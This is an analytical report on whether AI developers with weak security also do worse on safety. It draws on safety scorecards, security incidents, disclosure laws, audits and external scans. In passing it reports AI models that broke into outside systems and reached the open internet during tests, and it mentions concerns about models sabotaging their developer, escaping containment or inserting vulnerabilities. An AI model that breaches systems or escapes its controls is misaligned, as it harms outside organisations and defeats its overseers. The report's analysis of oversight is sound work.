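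Lee McAtee, who was in charge of health and safety at Los Alamos, disagreed. He gave the laboratory's current rate as 2.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers, against an Energy Department average of 1.8 at the end of 2003, ISHN reports. Their comparisons were partly different, since Holian was mainly interested in the other weapons laboratories and McAtee's average included places with less hazardous work. McAtee called the record "not too bad by most comparisons". McAtee (2005), in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, attributes the shutdown to the director's lack of confidence that the laboratory had identified its risks, which is a different complaint from a high injury rate.

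Holian admitted that there was only anecdotal evidence about how well the laboratory followed security rules. He then suggested that its respectable injury rate might mean people handled nuclear secrets carefully too. Nanos had made the same inference in the opposite direction, concluding from two failures that the culture was bad. Neither had a direct measure of security to compare with the safety figures.

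During the shutdown, teams identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, 430 of which needed attention before work could restart. The number is weak support for Nanos, because no other laboratory had gone through the same search and any large research site that examined itself for months would presumably produce a long list. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management, which GAO cites, is better support. In it, employees described excessive safety, security and environmental rules as an obstacle to their science, so the attitude was on record three years before the incidents and applied to both safety and security rules.

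The punishment may not have improved matters. In June 2005, soon after the shutdown ended, two employees accidentally inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One of them went to hospital but did not report the accident to management for seven weeks. Holian had warned that "zero tolerance for errors" was damaging morale, and staff who had watched five colleagues lose their jobs may have kept quiet as a result. One incident can't prove this, and the old habits may simply have survived. But a leader who treats every lapse as proof of bad character could receive fewer reports, which would make the organization less secure and less safe.

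### How much of this applies to AI developers?

Of this evidence, the findings on pressure and reporting probably apply best to AI developers. These companies are in a race, and both safety tests and security upgrades can delay a release. OpenAI's failure to act on warnings in the summer of 2026 hurt both its security and its testing. The link between careless security and careless safety may be stronger at young companies than at old ones, since a founder who still makes most of the decisions can influence every department directly. A large company has more layers of management, and some managers may resist the person at the top.

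AI developers may also have weak security simply because they are young. A company that has tripled its staff in a year may still use access rules from when everybody knew everybody else, even though its safety researchers may have joined because they care about safety. The studies of listed companies provide little evidence about such developers, because listed companies are mostly older and have auditors and settled procedures. The studies also rely on official records of misconduct, and AI safety has no equivalent of the workplace inspectors who have recorded violations for decades.

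The commercial argument has some force for a developer that keeps its weights closed, because the weights are among its most valuable possessions. Leaving them open to an ordinary criminal would be a sign of incompetence or great haste. But the developer wouldn't bear all the harm from a theft. If a thief used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of it. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend less on security than the public would like, perhaps deliberately. Weak protection against the strongest attackers could then be a sign of ordinary self-interest, which is also a reason to worry about the developer's safety work. None of this applies to a developer that has published its weights.

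With so few AI developers, any pattern among them is hard to trust. Suppose someone ranked six companies on security and on safety, and the two rankings were unrelated. The company with the worst security would still come last on safety one time in six. Averages over hundreds of firms can reveal a weak correlation, but they are a poor basis for judging a single developer.

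## Do AI developers with weaker security also do worse on safety?

AI developers that publish little about their security also tend to publish little about safety. It is much harder to tell whether they are actually worse at both, because almost every rating of them relies on what they choose to publish. Known security incidents are a partial check on these ratings, and match them only loosely.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

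The largest comparison is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, fifteen companies in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect any security the companies have built since.

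Three of the indicators concern model weights: a secure place to store them, a programme for detecting insider threats, and access only for staff whose jobs require it. On average, companies met 17 per cent of these. Eleven of the sixteen met none, and no company met all three. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two each, and Amazon and Google met one. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9 per cent in one passage of the published version, but the score table released with the preprint works out at 17.)

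The other 27 indicators are a rough measure of everything else the companies promised. Many concern safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting the results, but others, such as training workers to use AI, have little to do with safety.

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in exact proportion, 0 if there is no such tendency, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. If company *i* meets *x*ᵢ of the three security indicators and *y*ᵢ of the other 27, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then

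*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

For all sixteen companies, the table gives

*r* = 49.5 / √(10 × 434.4) ≈ 0.75

which is a strong correlation. (The totals in the preprint's text differ a little from the table and would give about 0.8.) Anyone who believes that weak security is a symptom of general carelessness might be tempted to stop there.

But most of the sixteen are not in the business of building the most powerful models. Six of them belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that are: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For these six alone,

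*r* = 3 / √(3.33 × 12) ≈ 0.47

The correlation falls because much of it came from the gap between the two groups. The six members met an average of 21 of the other 27 indicators, while the ten remaining companies averaged fewer than 12. All ten scored zero on weight security, so their security scores can't explain why some of them did better than others on the rest.

Even the 0.47 correlation is uncertain. Leaving out one of the six companies changes it to between 0.31 and 0.69, depending on which one is left out. With only six companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Microsoft and Meta show how loose the connection is. Both met 20 of the 27 other indicators, but Microsoft was among the best of the sixteen on weight security and Meta scored zero.

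### What a zero means

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Anthropic, for example, scored zero for limiting access to its model weights, although its own policy log describes how it was tightening that access in October 2024. The researchers either missed this evidence or did not think it was enough, so the score doesn't reflect what the company was doing.

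The security and safety scores both depend on how much a company publishes. Suppose two companies protect their weights equally well and test their models equally carefully, but one has a large policy team that publishes detailed accounts of this work. That company would score higher on both security and safety. If a few dozen companies differed only in how much they published, their scores would show a strong correlation even if good security and good safety were unrelated.

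Members of the Frontier Model Forum may also have had help from the forum's technical reports, which Wang and colleagues say were intended partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments. Members with access to the same advice might well describe their security and testing in similar ways.

Secrecy could bias the result in the other direction. A company with an excellent insider-threat programme has some reason not to describe it, since the description might help an insider avoid it. If the best-protected companies say the least, any real link between security and safety would look weaker in the published scores than it is. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security, but note that at least one company published enough to earn the point for each of the three indicators. Most of the others could probably have said more at little risk.

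Some of the zeros also aren't evidence of weak security. A company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to guard, and Wang and colleagues say the commitment makes little sense for such companies. Others, including Meta and Stability AI, had already published the weights of their best-known models. Companies with nothing to guard usually failed on security, yet the study gave full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound to companies that made no image or audio models.

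The scoring was not very precise either. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They at first disagreed on about a quarter, mostly because the commitments were vague, and settled these cases by discussing them with their colleagues. A one-point error hardly changes a score out of 27, but it moves a company a third of the way along the scale for weight security.

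### Ratings of written safety policies

The study of twelve safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI allows a similar test. They gave each framework a separate score for "containment measures", meaning defences against theft of a model's weights or escape by the model itself. The scores ranged from zero for xAI and the South Korean company Naver to 74 per cent for Amazon.

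The correlation between a company's containment score and its overall score is about 0.44, partly because containment counts towards the overall score. Excluding containment from the total lowers the correlation to about 0.34, which could easily be due to chance with only twelve companies.

Amazon lowers the correlation considerably. Its policy has nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards, which isn't surprising from a company that sells secure cloud computing to banks and governments, but its overall score was an ordinary 18 per cent. Without Amazon, the correlation rises to nearly 0.6. One could argue that Amazon is a special case and should be left out, or that it is exactly the kind of company a sceptic would predict, with a talent for security that doesn't carry over to other kinds of risk. Twelve companies are too few to settle the question.

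Stelling and colleagues also scored the policies on a second aspect of security, namely how clearly each one states what the defences must achieve. G42, the technology group from the United Arab Emirates, did best on the main part of this, with 90 per cent, because its policy ties a definite standard of protection to each level of capability. OpenAI did worst, with 10 per cent, although it was among the better companies at describing its actual measures. (SaferAI helped G42 to write its policy, as the paper discloses, so G42 may have known what the assessors would look for.)

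Across the twelve companies, the scores for security goals and security measures have a correlation of only about 0.14, so how well a company describes one half of its security policy barely predicts how well it describes the other. There is little reason, then, to expect either score to predict much about how the company tests for biological risks.

Two narrower scores give the symptom claim slightly more support. Containment measures have a correlation of about 0.49 with safeguards against misuse and about 0.39 with measures against loss of control. Companies that explain how they will prevent theft seem somewhat more likely to explain how they will prevent misuse. But neither correlation is large enough to rule out chance, and the scores cover only what the companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example. Its policy committed it to sharing its test results,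 but it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them.

### Two broader scorecards

AI Lab Watch rated seven companies in July 2025 in seven categories, including security. Its very demanding security standard required companies to prepare to protect their weights and code, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent and Anthropic 3 per cent. The other five, including OpenAI and Microsoft, scored zero.

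Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had the highest overall scores, with 27 and 21 per cent, so the correlation between security and everything else is about 0.76, nearly the same as for the White House commitments. This correlation depends entirely on two companies getting a few points out of a hundred. On a test that every company fails, a 3-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't mean much. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the scorecard, called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed his words more than his numbers.

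The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent of these ratings. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026 from evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

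None of the index's six areas is security. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. Security affects the grades only indirectly, through the area on safety frameworks. For that area, the experts used SaferAI's list of indicators, which includes measures against theft. A company could therefore leave its weights badly exposed without losing much of its grade.

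A company's score on the index also depends heavily on how much it cooperates. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a questionnaire, and the five that answered took the top five places. xAI, which had always answered before, did not answer this time and dropped from fourth place to seventh. Its silence probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But answering was itself one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer also gives the experts less to credit it for.

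The table shows these ratings for the companies that appear most often. The first two columns of figures come from the White House study, the next two from SaferAI's scores for written policies, and the last from the Future of Life Institute. A dash means the company was not rated.

| Company | Weight security, 2024 | Other 27 indicators, 2024 | Security measures in policy | Policy as a whole | Safety grade, July 2026 |
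|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | 81% | 40% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 67% | 85% | 40% | 33% | C |
| Google | 33% | 81% | 25% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 67% | 74% | 49% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 33% | 70% | 74% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 0% | 74% | 10% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | – | – | 0% | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | F |

Scores for five companies could suggest a very strong link. These companies have both a SaferAI security score and a grade for 2026, and both rank them in the same order: Anthropic and OpenAI, then Google, then Meta, then xAI. The correlation between the security scores and the numerical scores behind the institute's grades is about 0.98.

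The two companies that SaferAI rated highest for security, Amazon and Microsoft, are missing from the index. They also don't fit the pattern in SaferAI's own results, where both have good security scores but middling totals. If the institute had given them a D, the correlation would have been far weaker. The two ratings also aren't independent. SaferAI gave the institute its evidence on the companies' frameworks, and the institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of their safety research. Because the three scorecards draw on some of the same documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

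The evidence shows only that companies with nothing in writing about security, such as xAI, tend to have little in writing about safety. Among companies higher in the table, security scores do little to distinguish one from another.

### Break-ins, leaks and open databases

Incidents are useful evidence because they aren't a company's own account of its security. The best-known early case is an intrusion at OpenAI. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

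OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the break-in in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Both reasons were sensible, but a company can easily be wrong about who is behind a break-in, and the FBI might have been better able to find out.

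Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on controlling future models, sent members of the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers for comments. He also says the company told him that it fired him rather than giving him a warning because of the memo. OpenAI said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security and said that it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

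Nobody else heard the conversation in dispute, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissal counts for or against OpenAI's security. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for warning about security, which would probably make other staff reluctant to raise safety concerns. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it dismissed him for sharing internal documents outside the company, as a company that took security seriously might well do.

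Jan Leike, who had led Aschenbrenner's team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He listed security, monitoring and alignment among the subjects that deserved more of the company's attention. This is some of the better evidence for a common cause, because Leike had seen both safety and security at the company from the inside. But he left after a disagreement with its leaders, and one former employee's view of a firm with hundreds of staff is bound to be incomplete.

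None of this affected OpenAI's scores in the White House study. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately disclosed and excluded press reports and leaks, so that every company could control its own score. OpenAI therefore tied for first place on weight security a few months after the public learned of the intrusion. The researchers had good reasons for the rule, which treats companies alike however much press coverage they get, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether anyone had broken in.

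Anthropic had three security lapses within about a month in the spring of 2026: the early exposure of information about Mythos, the source code leak and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. The first two happened without an attacker. The third was probably the most serious because of the model's hacking abilities.

DeepSeek's best-known exposure was at least as basic. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. Anyone who found it earlier could have read the same records, but there is no public evidence about whether anyone did.

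In the spring of 2025 an xAI employee published a working key to the company's systems in a public code repository. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to have been trained for use at SpaceX and Tesla, Elon Musk's other companies. Such a key lets someone use a model without copying its weights, so the incident is more like the unauthorised use of Mythos than a theft of weights.

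### The best-rated company had the most lapses

These incidents do not match the safety ratings well. Anthropic has the highest grade in the 2026 index and the longest list of recent lapses. The experts could have known about all three lapses, since they used evidence from as late as June, but the index does not grade security. xAI and DeepSeek both failed the index, and each had an exposure that an amateur could have exploited. But an amateur could also have read Anthropic's unpublished documents or downloaded its source code, so these exposures do little to support the claim that weak security is a symptom of wider danger.

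The companies can't be clearly ranked by the severity of their lapses either, because the ranking depends on whether one worries more about privacy or hacking. DeepSeek exposed its users' private conversations, which none of Anthropic's publicly known lapses did. Anthropic lost control over who could use a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. DeepSeek had no secret model of that kind to lose, since it publishes the weights of its main models.

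The more natural conclusion is that careful and careless developers both make basic mistakes, especially when they are growing fast and rely on contractors. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since it came from OpenAI, which had the second-best grade. The break-in happened after the experts had finished collecting evidence, so it could not have lowered that grade.

### Why counting incidents is misleading

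The public hears about an incident only if somebody notices it and then somebody discloses it. The number of incidents on the public record is therefore roughly

known incidents = *n* × *d* × *q*

where *n* is the number that occurred, *d* is the share that anyone detects and *q* is the share of those that become public. A company can keep its count low by preventing incidents, but also by not looking for them or not talking about them.

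Suppose there are two invented companies, Alder and Birch. In a year, Alder has 4 incidents, detects 90 per cent of them and discloses 80 per cent of those, so the public will hear of about 3. Birch has 20 incidents, detects 30 per cent and discloses 10 per cent of those, so the public will probably hear of one or none (the expected number is 0.6). Judged by public reports, Alder would look almost five times as bad as Birch, although it had a fifth as many incidents.

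Anthropic, for example, would have looked safer if it hadn't searched its own logs. Two of the organisations its models attacked during tests had noticed nothing, so the public would have known of fewer incidents.

Companies whose mistakes are visible from outside will also do badly in a list of publicly known incidents, even if others have suffered worse ones internally. Wiz could find DeepSeek's database because it was on the open internet, and anyone could search for the key that the xAI employee had published. No outside researcher could have found the intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system in the same way. It stayed out of the news for more than a year, so a list drawn up at the end of 2023 would have omitted it.

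A developer's fame also affects how many of its security incidents become known. Security researchers get more attention for finding a hole in Anthropic's or DeepSeek's systems than in a small developer's, and reporters are more likely to write about it. Wiz examined DeepSeek just as the company was becoming famous around the world. A large company also has more products, staff and suppliers, so more can go wrong. Dividing the number of known incidents by the number of employees or users would correct for size, but not for incidents that nobody detects.

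An incident can still be useful evidence despite this bias. An open database full of private conversations reveals something about how DeepSeek managed that database, whatever its competitors may be hiding. But the bias makes companies harder to compare, because a long list of incidents may mean that a developer is careless, or that it detects incidents well and reports them honestly.

### What a company does after a warning

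A breach depends partly on the attacker and partly on luck, but the response to a warning depends much more on the company. OpenAI's missed alarms are therefore better evidence about the company than the attack on Hugging Face is. A developer that didn't know about an open database may only have been disorganised, but one that had been warned and still left it open for months was accepting a risk to other people, which is much closer to recklessness.

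xAI was slower than DeepSeek to respond to a warning about a leak. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for leaked keys, warned the xAI employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI first told the firm to use its reward programme for people who report flaws, and the code disappeared from public view a few hours later. DeepSeek closed its database soon after Wiz contacted the company.

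Most of xAI's delay has a possible innocent explanation. The first warning went to one employee, who may have ignored it or never seen it, and the company moved quickly once its security team knew. Even so, nobody else at xAI noticed for two months that a key to dozens of its private models was publicly visible. This lapse and the missing report on Grok 4 that summer are about the closest thing in the public record to a matched pair of failures, one in security and one in safety, at the same company in the same year. But two failures are too few to establish a pattern, and different people were probably responsible for them.

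DeepSeek's quick repair is less reassuring than it looks, because closing a database takes almost no effort and a company has strong reason to do it when a well-known security firm is about to publish its findings. A response is better evidence when it takes a lot of effort, as Anthropic's company-wide security drive of April 2026 did, although even then Anthropic overlooked its own safety evaluations.

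Warnings from staff may be the most useful evidence for judging security and safety together, because a company usually handles warnings about either through the same managers and rules. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on the quality of their whistleblowing policies and, separately, on whether employees seem able to use them. Meta shows why both checks are necessary. The institute considers Meta's written policy reasonable but says the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

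This kind of evidence has its own selection problem. The public usually doesn't hear about an internal warning that a company handled well, because the problem was fixed and the employee stayed. If the company handles a warning badly, the employee may leave and talk about it, or may sign an agreement and say nothing. The cases that become public are therefore mostly disputes, and each side has a reason to present events in its own favor. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board, for example, became public only after the company had dismissed him.

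## What can outsiders find out about a developer's security?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a developer's promises and its public website, but very little about who could copy its model weights. The most useful fact would probably be the number of people and automated accounts that can reach the weights, which developers don't usually publish. They write most of what they do publish for customers, investors or regulators, so an outsider has to work out what it implies about the risk of theft.

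### What companies write about themselves

Frontier safety frameworks are the easiest documents to find, but a company can make its security look better in one without lying. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about important decisions, which makes it hard to establish later that a company broke a commitment. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave the public reassurances that didn't match their companies' actions. A framework does show which attackers a company claims to be preparing for, and anyone who keeps the old versions can see if it lowers its aims.

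Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. These cards mostly cover what the model can do and how it behaves, and they come out late. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but had been using an early version internally since 24 February. During those six weeks, Anthropic had to guard an exceptionally good hacking tool, and outsiders learned of it only through the accidental exposure in March.

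Risk reports are newer and go further. The developer describes the dangers it sees from its models, including models it uses only internally, and argues that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February begins with the risk of sabotage by the company's own models. Anthropic plans to publish an overall report every three to six months. But according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review by outsiders.

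These reports can also be out of date when they appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August edition covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier. Two weeks after that cutoff, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Still, the August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Outsiders can learn from this that the company has an unusually valuable model to protect, but not how many people could steal it.

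### What the law now requires

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework that covers certain topics. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), one of these is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

Delaney and colleagues note that California and New York make companies follow the frameworks they write but set no minimum standard for them. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. These rules reward vague drafting, because a company that fails to keep out criminal gangs may be fined if it promised to do so but probably won't be if it promised only "appropriate" security. Companies can also redact parts of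 their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more. Signatories have to specify which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They also have to describe to the European AI Office every security measure they have put in place. A developer can skip the security commitment for a model less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because stealing such a model would add little danger. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

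| Rules | What they ask about security | Who sees the answers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework covering unreleased weights; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The public sees the framework, with redactions; a state office sees incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
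| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a state office, as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The attackers to be stopped; all security measures in place; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European AI Office; the public may get a summary | Voluntary to sign; EU enforcement of the underlying duties began in August 2026 |
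| US securities rules | Material cyber incidents within four business days; a yearly account of how the company manages cyber risk | The public | In force since December 2023 |

The rules differ most when a theft has not yet harmed anyone, such as when a spy copies a closed model's weights. In California, accessing or stealing weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would probably not have to report this theft. Under the EU code, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the breach. Neither set of rules guarantees that the public would find out.

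Small developers are exempt from most of these disclosure requirements. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Until such a law passes, a start-up with weak security can disclose almost nothing about it. Large companies take a greater risk by lying in a legally required document than in a blog post, but someone must first discover the lie, and the law sets up no programme of inspections.

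### What investors get to see

Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, and the attorney general can postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

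The test concerns harm to shareholders, which may be quite different from harm to the world. A developer's lawyers might decide that a theft of weights did not qualify if it helped terrorists but lost the developer few customers. Private companies have no duty to disclose such incidents to investors at large, so OpenAI did not have to tell them about its 2023 break-in. Anthropic came under the rules when its shares began trading in November 2026.

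Investors can also sue a company that describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors there had been no material changes to its risks. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Cases like this give a listed developer's lawyers a good reason to mention a known breach, or at least not to imply there hasn't been one.

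Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and the company warns in the filing that if they misbehave they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also warns that it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude.

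Warnings like these show that a company's managers and lawyers have thought of a danger, but not how well the company has guarded against it. Listing every conceivable risk gives a company some legal protection, so a careful developer and a careless one could publish the same paragraph. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that count are worth close attention. He thinks Anthropic downplays the danger quite a lot, despite listing 93 pages of risks, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

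Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC in June, long before the public saw a version. The SEC staff's written questions about such drafts normally become public some weeks after the shares are sold. These exchanges are worth checking because companies sometimes have to explain a vague passage in their replies.

### Audits and certificates

Customers who want independent evidence of a software company's security usually ask for an audit, which tends to mean SOC 2 or ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read either report. ISO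 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Companies can show the certificate to anyone but usually keep the auditor's findings private.

The company decides what the audit covers, so an ISO 27001 certificate for a developer's customer service might leave out its research computers. In a SOC 2 examination, the company also writes the list of controls for the auditor to test. Forging one of these documents is a less common problem, since it would be fraud and customers could check with the auditor.

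Calder, the invented developer whose 300 researchers could all copy its weights, would probably pass such an audit. One of its controls might be that only authorised staff can read the weight files and that managers review the authorisations every quarter. The auditor would pick some names, find their signed forms and report no exceptions. All 300 researchers are authorised, so the control works as Calder described it. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires a test in which a skilled team tries to steal the weights, and neither grades developers on RAND's scale.

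Companies that pass security audits can still be robbed. The American retailer Target passed an audit under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. Audits can still catch neglect. A large developer that couldn't pass one would probably be failing at basic things, such as removing the accounts of people who have left, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

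Specialists can run much tougher tests. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier "red-teaming", in which hired experts attack a company's systems, as the second most cost-effective task in AI security. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and security audits to AI developers. They disclose that the company could profit if the recommendations succeed. Independent reviewers chosen under RAND's procedures checked the paper for bias. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the tests in which Claude reached the open internet, so hiring a specialist firm does not rule out basic mistakes.

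### Rewards, leaks, whistleblowers and trials

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The Future of Life Institute counts bounties among its 37 indicators and praises Meta for extending its bounty program to catastrophic risks. A bounty suggests that a company is willing to hear about its mistakes, but announcing one takes little effort. The rules usually forbid much of what a spy would try, such as tricking employees or entering buildings, and participants start without an insider's access. Outsiders also rarely see how many serious flaws people reported or how long the company took to fix them.

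Accidents sometimes reveal more than a company would choose to publish. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine put Anthropic's source code leak at roughly 1,900 files. Analysts who went through them found 44 switches for unreleased features and about 40 tools that the coding agent could use only with permission. The leak let outsiders examine how Anthropic restrains an agent on a customer's computer, but it did not help them judge the company's controls on its own staff.

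An employee can supply that kind of information. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told American authorities that about half the company's staff had access to sensitive live systems. Twitter called his account inaccurate. Knowing what share of a developer's staff can access model weights would be extremely valuable, but the public would have the same difficulty checking the figure. Whistleblowers take considerable risks, which is some reason to listen to them. SB 53 protects staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. The law may give less protection to an engineer who happens to notice an unlocked server.

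Trial evidence is harder to fake because the other side can challenge it. Prosecutors described how Linwei Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work there while he was in China. Outsiders can see from these details which of Google's controls failed. But Ding began uploading files in 2022, and the public first heard about it when prosecutors charged him in March 2024. A developer's security might improve a lot in that time.

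### What a scan from outside can measure

Anyone can examine the internet-facing part of a company's network without asking permission. Scanning tools show which machines respond, what software they run and whether their security certificates are valid. Several companies turn these measurements into security ratings, similar to credit scores.

There is evidence that these measurements can predict ordinary trouble. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues collected 258 features of each organisation's network, all of them measurable from outside. Five of the features recorded signs of mismanagement:

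- mail servers that would pass on anybody's messages
- domain-name servers that would answer anybody's queries
- domain-name servers that used predictable port numbers, which makes their answers easier to forge
- web certificates that browsers had no reason to trust
- errors in announcing routes to the rest of the internet

Most of the other features tracked how often an organisation's addresses had appeared on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other people's machines. The researchers used more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014 to train and test a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had an incident and 10 per cent of those that didn't.

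Those error rates sound better than they would feel in practice. If a share *b* of all organisations will have a reported incident in the period, then

share of flagged organisations that have one = 0.9*b* / [0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)]

If *b* is 2 per cent (an invented figure), then among 1,000 organisations the method would flag 18 of the 20 that will have an incident and 98 of the 980 that won't. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged organisations would have an incident. That is useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, who can charge all 116 a little more, but much less useful to someone judging one AI company. Mingyan Liu, the study's senior researcher, had a commercial interest in the method as a co-founder of QuadMetrics, which sold security predictions. The credit-scoring company FICO bought QuadMetrics in 2016.

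Most later tests of commercial ratings reached similar conclusions, but most came from companies with a commercial interest in the results. SecurityScorecard, a ratings company, advertises that organisations with its lowest grade, F, are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with an A. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported that 14 measures from another ratings company, Bitsight, had a statistically significant correlation with security incidents. Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan arranges insurance against cyberattacks, so both gain if companies take such scores seriously. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin et al., 2021), an academic study, compared several services' assessments of the same organisation and found that the scores were inconsistent.

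Even a perfect scan would reveal little about who can copy an AI developer's weights. Calder might well get an A, since its network is in good order and the danger comes from 300 people who already have access to it. A scan can't detect a bribed engineer, a compromised supplier or a forgotten copy on a private machine. Many developers also rent their computers, so a scan may partly measure the security of Amazon or Microsoft. A company that cares about its score can fix only the few things that ratings companies measure.

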